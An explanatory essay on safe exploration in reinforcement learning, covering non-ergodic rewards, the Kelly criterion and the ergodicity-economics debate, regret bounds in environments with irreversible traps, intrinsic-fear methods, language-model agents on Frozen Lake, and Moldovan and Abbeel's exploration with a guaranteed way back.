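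One failure matters so much here because the robot loses everything it would have earned afterwards. With 10,000 time steps left, the robot would earn 40,000 points on the safe route. A 1% risk of losing them lowers its expected total by 400 points, far more than a trip can earn. A robot near retirement has less to lose, so in its last 800 steps or so it earns more on average by taking the direct route.

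How much a failure matters also depends on whether anyone can repair it. Suppose the owner can immediately replace a destroyed robot for C points. The robot then earns an average of (89.1 − 0.01C)/10 points per time step on the direct route, against 4 on the safe route, so the direct route is better if C is below 4,910. The average per trip is a sensible guide again because losing a robot is now just a routine deduction of points.

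### Does the robot show that expected values mislead?

The standard objective in reinforcement learning is the expected sum of rewards over a whole run, and the table shows that this sum already penalises destruction. An agent that maximised it over 500 trips would take the safe route. Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce their criticism of expected reward as an objective, but the mistake in the example is to maximise the average reward of a single trip. They themselves conclude that short-term averages can mislead.

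Most learning algorithms, though, discount future rewards, which can bring back a short-term view unnoticed. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With the common choice γ = 0.99, and with each trip's points credited on arrival, the direct route is worth about 770 points and the safe route about 359. The agent would choose the direct route, despite near-certain destruction, because it gives hardly any weight to what happens after a few hundred steps. With γ = 0.9999, the values are about 8,100 and 40,000, and the agent would choose the safe route. Baumann and colleagues list how discounting relates to ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open question.

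### The coin toss

A longer horizon doesn't help in their main example, a betting game that they trace to *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), by Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann. A gambler starts with 100 points and bets on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails takes away 40% of it. If many gamblers stake everything each time, their average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05.

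A gambler starts with 100 points and flips a fair coin each round, multiplying their wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.9, so with equal numbers of each, wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. Their average is 110.25, although three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds, the mean is about 13,150 points, but the median is about 0.5 and only 14% of gamblers are ahead.

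With more rounds, the probability of being ahead keeps falling while mean wealth keeps rising, because a tiny, shrinking group of gamblers becomes enormously rich. An agent that maximises expected wealth should stake everything in every round, even though almost every agent that does so ends up with nearly nothing.

The remedy is to stake less. If the gambler stakes a fraction F of current wealth each time, the average growth of the logarithm of wealth per round is

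½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

This is largest when 0.1 − 0.4F = 0, which gives F = 0.25. The result is an example of the Kelly criterion, a 1956 rule for sizing bets.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of the mean per round | Growth of a typical run per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% |

If a group of gamblers pooled and redistributed their wealth after every round, each would receive close to the mean, so the mean would be the relevant figure. Similarly, a company with thousands of delivery robots earns close to the average per robot. A single agent with a single stake has no one to pool with, so its own result may be far from the mean.

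### What a learning algorithm did with the game

A real learning algorithm sees only a finite number of games, so it might never encounter the rare large fortunes that make staking everything look attractive. Baumann and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained PPO for 100,000 episodes to choose the fraction to stake, then ran the finished policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, from a starting wealth of 100. They also trained PPO on the change in the logarithm of wealth, and on a transformation learned from data by a separate procedure.

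| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

PPO with ordinary rewards ruined most of its agents. It also had the lowest mean over the test's 100 runs, but over a million runs of the same policy, the mean rose to about 48,010. PPO had learned a policy whose mean depends on very rare, very large wins, and 100 runs were too few to include them. Even the higher mean is far below the theoretical mean for full stakes, about 10²³ after 1,000 rounds.

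Agents trained on the transformed rewards did much better but still fell short of the best policy, staking exactly a quarter every time, which would give a median of about 49,800. Baumann and colleagues report that results varied between training runs and that these agents sometimes learned to stake nothing.

### Three remedies

The learned transformation is one of three remedies that Baumann and colleagues review in 2026. It changes the scale on which the agent measures its return, so that a typical fluctuation has the same size at every level. If v(u) is the variance of the next change when the current return is u, the transformation is

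h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u).

In the coin toss with full stakes, the next change is +0.5u or −0.4u, which has a standard deviation of 0.45u. The integral of 1/(0.45u) is log(u)/0.45, so the formula recovers the logarithm. In practice, the algorithm estimates v by fitting a smooth curve to past returns. The 2023 paper also tested the method on two standard control problems. It helped slightly in balancing a pole on a cart. When the researchers lengthened the link of a simulated robot arm after training, only the agent with transformed rewards still performed well.

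This method needs a record of returns before it can improve the policy, and Baumann and colleagues collected theirs by playing the coin toss with full stakes. In a simulator, this puts no real money at risk. A gambler using real money would probably lose most of it while collecting the data needed to learn that full stakes are a bad idea.

Another remedy adds the long-run growth rate G to the usual objective:

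(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × G,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm estimates G from the geometric mean of the returns over a sliding window of recent steps. With λ = 1, it learned a winning strategy for the coin toss. It also did better than a standard method on the pole-balancing task and on a simulated moon landing. But it currently works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, and someone has to tune both λ and the length of the window.

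The remaining approach keeps the same rewards but makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode, so that gains and losses compound before it updates its policy. Suppose the agent can keep its wealth unchanged or take a risk that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises the expected value of one round should take the risk if the chance of losing is below 56%, while one that maximises long-run growth should take it only below 44%. With a fair coin, the first agent should therefore accept and the second should refuse. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained over repeated choices move towards the 44% limit.

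All three methods have so far worked only in fairly simple simulated environments. Baumann and colleagues also point out that nobody yet has a principled way to measure how non-ergodic a task's rewards are.

### Irreversible mistakes and non-ergodic rewards

The robot and the coin toss appear side by side in the paper, but they illustrate different problems. No single toss is irreversible, because wealth never reaches exactly zero and two heads more than make up for one tail. The gambler loses by repeating a bad bet, and could recover at any point by staking less. (Real money has a smallest unit, however. A gambler who starts with $100 and stakes everything typically has less than a cent after about 175 rounds, and then the game is over.)

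The robot that always takes the direct route has the opposite combination: it is certain to be destroyed, yet its rewards are asymptotically ergodic. Baumann and colleagues prove that rewards have this property if the policy leads to a single recurrent class and the agent doesn't cycle through that class's states with a fixed period. The direct route meets this condition because every robot that keeps using it ends up destroyed, which makes "destroyed" the only recurrent class. A destroyed robot earns nothing, so the average reward across many robots at late times is zero, and so is the average over one endless run.

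The paper also lists states with no exit as a cause of non-ergodicity. This is correct under the strict definition, since the expected reward on the first trip is 89.1 and the long-run average is zero. But such states don't necessarily break ergodicity under the asymptotic definition, as the direct route shows.

A trap does make rewards non-ergodic in the asymptotic sense when some runs fall into it and others escape it for good. Suppose a robot can cross the crowd once, again with a 1% risk, to reach a better depot where a safe route earns 85 points per trip. The long-run average over many robots is 0.99 × 85 = 84.15 points per trip. No robot earns that amount, because 99% of them earn 85 and the rest earn nothing.

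| Situation | Can the agent make an irreversible mistake? | Do the late averages agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving unbreakable mugs in a fixed routine | No | Yes |
| Taking the direct route forever | Yes | Yes, both are zero |
| Crossing the crowd once | Yes | No |
| Staking everything on each toss | No | No |

A designer who checks only whether the averages agree could therefore approve a policy that is sure to destroy the robot. Conversely, a method that solves the coin-toss problem doesn't help an agent identify which street has the dangerous crowd. An agent that doesn't know this in advance has to learn it, and some versions of this learning problem are provably unsolvable by any algorithm.

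A related difficulty is that the agent may not know which environment it is in. Baumann and colleagues imagine that the owner may deploy the robot in a small town or a big city, where the risks on the street differ. A policy that maximises the average over both places may be wrong in each. The robot needs to adapt to where it is, but if it can only measure the risk by using the street, it may be destroyed while doing so.

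### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The coin toss comes from a larger dispute about how to make risky decisions. Economists commonly start from expected utility theory, which values an option at Σ pᵢU(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and the utility function U expresses how good each outcome is for the person choosing. Peters argued in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) that this theory assumes ergodicity without justification. He and his colleagues propose maximising the long-run growth of wealth instead, an approach they call ergodicity economics.

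Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply to Peters that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time. The theory ranks probability distributions, and it applies equally to a decision that one person makes once. That person doesn't have to receive the expected utility, just as a homeowner with a 1% risk of fire will either have a fire or not. They argue that only Peters's theory needs an ergodicity assumption.

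Their criticism is convincing for the coin toss. If U is the logarithm of wealth, an agent that maximises expected utility stakes a quarter of its wealth, as the growth rule recommends. The game is therefore an argument against maximising expected money, which expected utility theory doesn't require. Training PPO on log wealth amounts to changing the utility function from wealth to its logarithm.

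Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, makes a similar comparison for an investor who divides money between a safe and a risky asset. In the most common form of expected utility theory, the best share to put in the risky asset depends on the investor's risk aversion. The growth rule gives the same formula with risk aversion fixed at 1, and Toda traces the rule to work from the 1950s. Toda also argues that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions and offers no solution for cases where people earn, spend and save over several periods. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong, since the investment rule is a testable prediction, as Toda acknowledges.

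Doctor and colleagues also criticize the growth rule directly, by comparing two processes that each start with $10,000 and run for three rounds. Process A multiplies wealth by 0.001 every round and leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99%, and otherwise by 10^−200,000, so it almost certainly ends with $10 million. But the rare loss is so large that B's average growth rate is lower than A's. The growth rule therefore ranks A above B, a ranking nearly everyone would reject.

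The fullest reply is *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018, revised September 2026). Peters and Adamou agree that the two theories recommend the same choices when the utility function matches the way wealth grows. In their account, the situation determines the right function, which is linear if gains and losses add up and logarithmic if they multiply. Expected utility theory leaves the function to personal taste, which is why they say that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". For example, the theory permits a linear function in the coin toss, but the agent's actual utility then almost surely declines over time.

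Peters and Adamou also say their theory is testable because it predicts that people will become more cautious when gains and losses start to multiply, and they cite experiments that found such a change. Doctor and colleagues had criticised an early experiment of this kind. Participants made 312 choices in each condition, but only 10, drawn at random, counted towards the payment. The researchers also limited final payments, so wealth did not grow in a purely additive or multiplicative way. Multiplied gains are harder to work out, and people may have been more cautious simply because they were less sure of the odds. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), Hulme, Peters and others maintain that laboratory results support the theory where its predictions differ from those of expected utility.

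Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how long the process lasts. Peters and Adamou prefer one process to another if its probability of being ahead approaches 1 over time. In the economists' example, which stops after three rounds, A would need about 6,900 rounds to be ahead of B in most runs. A growth rate is a poor guide to three rounds but a good one for a gambler who will play thousands.

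Irreversible decisions often come only once, and the growth rule may give no answer for a decision made only once. In 99% of cases, a robot that crosses the crowd to the better depot will eventually be ahead of one that stays where it is, and waiting longer cannot raise that figure. Neither choice meets the standard that Peters and Adamou set. Expected utility theory can compare the two, but only after the owner has decided how bad losing the robot would be.

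## Can an agent learn by trial and error where one error may end it?

Sometimes it can, but no algorithm can do so reliably in every environment. A small example with two doors is enough to prove this.

### Two doors that look alike

An agent stands in a hall where it earns 0.5 points per step. The hall has two identical doors. One leads to a room where the agent earns 1 point per step, and the other leads to a room where it earns nothing. Once the agent enters either room, it cannot leave. The agent knows all of this except which door leads to which room.

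An agent's regret is the reward it has lost compared with the best policy for its environment. Here, the best policy goes through the good door at once and earns T points in T steps, so

regret after T steps = T − (points the agent has earned).

An agent that stays in the hall earns 0.5T, so its regret is 0.5T. An agent that picks a door at random earns either T or nothing, with equal probability, so its expected earnings and expected regret are also 0.5T.

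A cleverer strategy doesn't help. Suppose there are two versions of the building, one with the good room on the left and one with it on the right. Until the agent opens a door, it sees the same things in both, so its probability of opening a given door at a given step is the same in both. After it goes through a door, it earns 1 point per step in one version and 0 in the other. Averaged over the two versions, it therefore earns 0.5 at every step, whatever it does. Its average regret is exactly 0.5T, so its expected regret is at least 0.5T in at least one version.

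If the doors opened from both sides, the agent could try one, find that the room gives no points, walk back through the hall and take the other. Even after a million steps, its regret would be at most the 1.5 points lost on this detour, compared with an expected 500,000 points when the doors lock behind it.

Outside information reduces the loss. If a faded sign marks one room as the good one and such signs are right 90% of the time, an agent that follows the sign has an expected regret of 0.1T. But one agent in ten still ends up in the worthless room, and the expected regret grows in proportion to time.

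### What the standard guarantees assume

Researchers have nevertheless proved strong guarantees for learning by trial and error. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published a well-known algorithm, UCRL2, in 2010. It considers every MDP compatible with its observations so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. If that choice was too optimistic, the lower-than-expected rewards correct the agent's estimates.

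Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give this upper limit on the algorithm's expected regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

34 D √(Γ S A T ln(3T²)) + 1/3.

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Γ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. D, the diameter of the environment, is the expected travel time by the quickest route between the two states that are furthest apart. Apart from the logarithm, the limit grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

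The constants in the limit are large, so the limit is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, Γ = 2 and D = 10, it drops below T, the most an agent could lose in T steps, only after about 375 million steps. In practice the algorithm may learn much sooner.

The guarantee requires that the agent can get from every state to every other. If the doors are one-way, the agent can't return to the hall from either room, so D is infinite and the limit is meaningless. Optimism is also a bad strategy there. Once UCRL2 has learned that the hall gives a reward of 0.5, it ranks an unopened door that might lead to a reward of 1 higher, so the agent goes through it.

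Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, achieves regret that grows roughly with √T even when the diameter is infinite. They assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so their result covers states that the agent can never enter, but not traps. The paper's title suggests that they solve the problem of traps too, and they promise in the abstract efficient learning in "any finite Markov Decision Process".

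States that the agent can never enter are common in practice. A standard test problem about a taxi has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them can never occur. The learning algorithm UCRL keeps trying to reach these states because it assumes their rewards are high, and its regret grows in proportion to time. If TUCRL has tried an action often enough without observing a particular transition, it ignores that transition and reconsiders it only from time to time.

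Fruit and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even without traps. Suppose the hall has a single door, and the room behind it gives a reward of 1 and has an exit, so the agent can lose only time. The door may be jammed, so that each push opens it with a small probability ε, or it may be bricked up. A step spent pushing earns nothing. While the door stays shut, the agent can't be sure which case it is in. With ε = 1%, about 37% of jammed doors are still shut after 100 pushes. No algorithm can both get through jammed doors in a reasonable time (polynomial in 1/ε) and keep its regret logarithmic when the door is bricked up.

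### Why an agent may have to try everything

Regret compares the agent with one that knew the right door from the start, which may seem too harsh a standard. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies a much weaker standard and reaches an equally bleak result.

Let V^π(h) be the discounted future reward that an agent with policy π can expect after a history h of actions and observations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

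V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1,

where h_t is its history up to step t. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of these gaps over time goes to zero.

An agent meets this standard if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is. An agent locked in the worthless room meets it, because no policy could earn anything there. But an agent that stays in the hall forever to avoid the risk of being trapped does not, because the good room is still available.

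Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity. Suppose an agent regularly passes a red button but never presses it again after the tenth time. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the eleventh press and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that press, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second, the best policy presses the button and has a value of 1, and the gap between that and the agent's value never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in every environment. The same argument rules out stopping after any number of presses, and it also applies to longer sequences of actions.

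If each press has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this limit is 37% after 1,000 presses and less than 0.005% after 10,000. It approaches zero as n grows, so an agent that never stops pressing is certain to be destroyed.

The theorem covers any event, including the deletion of a customer database. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or whatever a person who examined its history would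 call destruction.

Being "incapacitated" is not always as bad as it sounds. Cohen and colleagues reason that an advanced agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself, so one that can't must have lost much of its ability to act. But a warehouse robot behind a good fence may also be unable to destroy itself, and its owner would want that. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program.

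### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

The agent must be prepared for every computable environment. If its designer can rule out the environment in which the eleventh press leads to endless reward, the argument for that press fails. Cohen and colleagues chose such a broad class because the real world isn't a small, fully visible MDP. They also thought that if the difficulty arose only in simple models, people might expect it to fade as AI improves.

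They also assume that the real environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. An agent that found one could stop exploring, but the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed so far try everything even without this assumption.

The conclusion also depends on the danger staying above a fixed level. If the chance of destruction were 1/4 on the first press, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, half of all agents would survive infinitely many presses. An agent that could make each repetition sufficiently safer than the last would have a chance of surviving forever.

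The theorem gives no time limit, so it doesn't imply that a robot with a five-year service life will probably be destroyed in that time. The version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents also requires the dangerous opportunity to come up in a lasting share of all time steps, not just infinitely often.

### Does a sensible agent need to be asymptotically optimal?

Cohen and colleagues largely accept the objection that nobody would want an agent to press a dangerous button forever because of a far-fetched hope. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, which was sensible but meant he was not asymptotically optimal. They conclude that researchers on safe exploration need a goal other than asymptotic optimality. The more familiar goal of keeping regret low would not solve the problem, because it is even more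 demanding.

An agent can instead maximise its expected reward given what it believes about the environment. Such a Bayesian agent may reasonably stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action never gives a reward and a 25% belief that it does so from the start, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, even if the action would start giving rewards at step 200.

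This goal permits caution but doesn't ensure it. A Bayesian agent in the hall that is 60% confident in the left door will open it, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, it will end up in the worthless room 40% of the time.

A more cautious agent can choose the action with the best worst case. It will stay in the hall forever, where it is safe but earns half a point less per step than it would in the good room. Cohen and colleagues propose a different goal, which is to do at least as well as a mentor. Another is to explore only where the agent can get back to where it started. None of these goals requires the agent to find the best policy in every environment, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them.

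### The failures an agent never sees

Even if nobody asks for a guarantee, the agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous. Its own experience leaves out the most important examples, because anything that destroys the agent also ends its record. A delivery robot that has worked for a year has data on the rain, kerbs, dogs and low batteries it survived, but none on the kind of crowd that destroys robots.

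If a method learns to recognise danger from examples, and every situation on record ended safely, a model that labels everything "safe" fits the data perfectly. Near misses can help when a fatal failure looks like a worse version of a minor one. For example, a robot that has often had to slow down because of a low battery can learn to recharge before it runs flat in the middle of a road. But some fatal failures look like routine success. If the migration agent has so far deleted only files that nobody needed, its record will link deletion with good results.

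Learning from an expert's successes leaves a similar gap. In *SWIFTSAGE*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on an expert program's action sequences in a simulated science laboratory. The sequences contained only the shortest correct solutions, so the model had trouble learning how to fix mistakes.

The missing examples have to come from another source, such as a simulator, a designer's list of forbidden actions, or the records of other agents that failed. Those records help only if the data was sent elsewhere before the agent was lost. If a robot stores its camera images only on board, the best evidence may be lost with the robot.

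### Networks that forget their disasters

Some agents learn to avoid a disaster and later forget what they learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), then a leading method for playing video games. A DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and trains it on stored experience. As the agent learns to avoid accidents, they make up an ever smaller share of its training data, so the network gradually forgets them and the agent starts to repeat the same mistakes. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that would have to hit pedestrians occasionally to retain what it had learned about avoiding them.

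"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" describes a simple game in which an agent learns to avoid a fatal mistake and then makes it again. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more for standing higher up, but the hill ends in a cliff just past its highest point, and falling off ends the game. The best policy is to move right below a certain height and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN) soon learned to avoid the fall, but with more training it ended up always moving right, and the player fell again.

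Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm permanently stores the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of both, so the dangerous states never fade from its training data. The DQN then learns from the target

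r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and λ sets the strength of the fear.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model that looked only a few steps ahead was unreliable because the pole was already bound to fall by the time the model gave a warning. In Atari games, agents with a fear model lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they died about as often while scoring more points.

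Lipton and colleagues also prove that fear lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely comes near danger. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. On the hill they used λ = 40, so even with ε = 1% the average reward could fall by 0.4, a large part of the maximum of 1. This makes the guarantee weak for tasks where the best policy has to work close to danger, such as shaving a customer, one of their own examples.

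The method solves the problem of forgetting, but the fear model has no dangerous states to learn from until the agent has suffered its first catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, since the agent only has to recognise catastrophes "after the fact". In a video game, the agent can learn from a catastrophe because the player gets another life. Research on fear as a learning signal has continued, for example in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

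### The cost of learning on a frozen lake

Language-model agents can keep written notes instead of relying on what a network retains. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps in a text version of the game Frozen Lake. The agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The board has a safe route, but about 90% of the squares off that route are holes. The agent can read only its own position and the kind of square it is standing on, so it discovers a hole by falling in. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for falling. Either outcome ends the episode, and the agent starts again on the same board.

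Each agent had 300 moves in total, spread over as many episodes as it needed, and the language model was GPT-4o. Since the total score is the number of successes minus the number of falls, a negative score sets a minimum for the falls:

| Agent | What it keeps for later episodes | Average score | Average falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Nothing | −80.0 | At least 80 |
| ReAct | Only a short history of recent moves | −265.2 | At least 265 |
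| Reflexion | Up to five written lessons | −61.1 | At least 61 |
| ReAct with facts | A list of facts | 20.2 | Not clear from the score |
| Fact-based planner | A list of facts | 31.8 | Not clear from the score |

ReAct, which reasons briefly before each action, must have fallen on the first move of most episodes and then made the same move again. An agent that moves at random survives longer because it often bumps into the edge of the board, which keeps it in place and gives it fewer chances to fall. Its longer survival therefore doesn't mean that ReAct was further from solving the puzzle.

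Reflexion has the model write a short lesson after each episode. The fact-based planner instead has the model extract specific facts, such as the position of a hole. It keeps only facts that would have improved its predictions of the episode that just ended. Before each move, the planner uses these facts to simulate up to three moves ahead.

The facts seem to account for most of the improvement. Two other methods that searched ahead without them scored −56.2, slightly better than Reflexion, and −83.3, which was worse. The planner scored higher than ReAct with facts, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the simulation helped on this board. A newer model than GPT-4o might be less likely to repeat a fatal first move, but it couldn't see the holes either.

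Without resets, none of these agents could have used what it learned from a fall. ReAct's run would have ended with the first of its 265 falls, and Reflexion would have written its first lesson too late to use it. The planner would have had the same problem because, as Holt and colleagues explain, it first learns where the holes are by trial and error.

Even a perfect learner would face the same problem. Suppose the only safe route zigzags across the board and all the squares off it are holes. An agent that moves only right or down then has to choose between a safe square and a hole five times, each much like the choice between the two doors. If it guesses each time but never repeats a mistake, it falls 2.5 times on average before it reaches the goal. With resets, it loses a few short episodes, but without them, 31 out of 32 such agents end up in a hole.

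Lin and colleagues had already warned that Reflexion may be impractical for many real tasks because actions in failed attempts "can be irrecoverable". Their own agent asks a language model during the attempt whether it has made any mistakes and how to fix them. It averaged 84.7 out of 100 in the simulated laboratory, compared with 45.3 for Reflexion, although it also had the module trained on expert solutions. Checking during the attempt helps if a stove is broken and the agent can look for another source of heat. On the lake, the check would come too late because the agent would already have fallen into a hole.

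A group of agents can do better than a single one if they share their records. If each agent reports its position before every move, the next one knows where the last one fell. On the zigzag board, an average of 2.5 agents would be lost before one got across, and every later agent could follow its route. A company that sends cheap robots down the same street every day may accept such losses, but a company with only one customer database would have to learn from other companies' losses.

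## How can an agent explore and still keep a way back?

An agent that must avoid even one serious loss can explore only places it can return from. People often learn dangerous skills this way. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a beginner with a remote-controlled helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again, then practises steering it low enough that it would land safely if switched off. Skiers likewise avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift.

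### What counts as a safe policy?

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition involves two policies. The agent explores with an outbound policy until somebody recalls it. It then switches to a return policy, which should bring it back to its home state s₀. If S_T is the state in which the recall finds the agent, the outbound policy is δ-safe when

there is a return policy π_r such that E[P^π_r(the agent reaches s₀ | it starts in S_T)] ≥ δ.

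The agent doesn't know exactly how its environment works, so its belief assigns a probability to each version it considers possible. The expectation E averages over these versions, the chance events on the way out, and the time of the recall. The recall has the same chance of coming at every step. In the largest experiment this chance was 0.1%, so the recall came after 1,000 steps on average.

Moldovan and Abbeel say informally that the agent could return with probability δ if someone recalled it at any time. Their formula is weaker than that because it averages over recall times. Suppose a rover can certainly get home during its first 4,000 steps and then drives into a crater that it can't leave. With a 0.1% chance of recall per step, the recall comes in time in about 98.2% of cases. The policy is therefore 0.98-safe, even though a rover that hasn't been recalled by step 4,000 is sure to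 be lost.

### Why simpler rules fail

A list of forbidden states and actions may not be enough to preserve a way back, because whether an action is safe can depend on how often the agent repeats it. Suppose a ledge gives way in 2% of crossings. A rover that crosses it once and comes back over it has a 96% chance of getting home, while one that crosses it 50 times has a 36% chance. A list can't rule out the reckless trip without also ruling out the useful one. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, one policy has an 80% chance of return, while another that uses the same action is certain to end in a trap.

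The agent must also know enough to find the way back. Suppose the rover can drive down into a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and nothing shows which is which. Some policy would take the rover home with certainty, but the rover doesn't know which one, just as the agent in the hall didn't know which door to open, so half the time it will choose the pit. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works well enough across the situations the agent considers possible.

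Planning with average behaviour is a less obvious mistake. Suppose the way home leads through a gate that is either unlocked or locked for good, with equal probability. An agent that plans with the average treats each push as a separate 50% chance of opening the gate, so it calculates that ten pushes will succeed with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. But if the first push fails, all the others will too, so the chance of getting home is only 50%.

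### A cautious estimate of the chance of return

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof is based on 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause of the form "X or Y or Z". They translate the puzzle into a route where the agent leaves home by a one-way road and must return through one checkpoint per clause, each with three gates. A gate is open if its variable has the required value, and the agent considers all combinations of values equally likely. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so working out whether it has any chance is as hard as solving the puzzle.

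Their algorithm avoids this difficulty by testing a stricter condition that is easier to calculate. It does plan with average dynamics, but it subtracts a penalty for every action with an uncertain effect:

σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))].

Here P is the true transition probability, which the agent doesn't know, and p is the average of P under the agent's belief. The penalty is zero if the agent knows the action's transition probabilities, and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the resulting estimate never exceeds the chance of return under the agent's belief.

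The gate shows how this works. If it is unlocked with probability q, the penalty for each push is −2q(1 − q). The estimated chance v of getting home then satisfies

v = q + (1 − q)v − 2q(1 − q),

which gives v = 2q − 1.

| Actual chance of getting home | Estimate from average dynamics | Estimate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 95% | 100% | 90% |

The penalty makes the agent overestimate the risk by a factor of two. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor in one of their experiments, where the agent treated a 20% risk of being cut off as a 40% risk.

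The algorithm plans in two steps. It first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the outbound policy that collects the largest exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting poorly known places, while keeping the average chance of return above δ. Linear programming solves both steps efficiently. The second step can produce a policy that chooses between several actions at random, which sometimes made the agent wander. In those cases the agent takes the safest of the proposed actions. After every move it updates its belief and plans again.

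### Exploring a simulated Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover, using real height maps of an area 2 km long and 1 km wide. The rover moved between squares 20 m across. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so a steep-sided crater was a trap. After 15,000 steps, the researchers measured how much uncertainty (entropy) the rover had removed from its height map:

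| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Agents with a safety constraint also explored more than agents without one on randomly generated grids. But a stricter constraint reduced how much the rover learned. With δ = 0.98, it learned only about a fifth as much as with δ = 0.70, and with δ = 1 it could not explore at all. A rover that planned with average dynamics and no penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with δ = 0.98.

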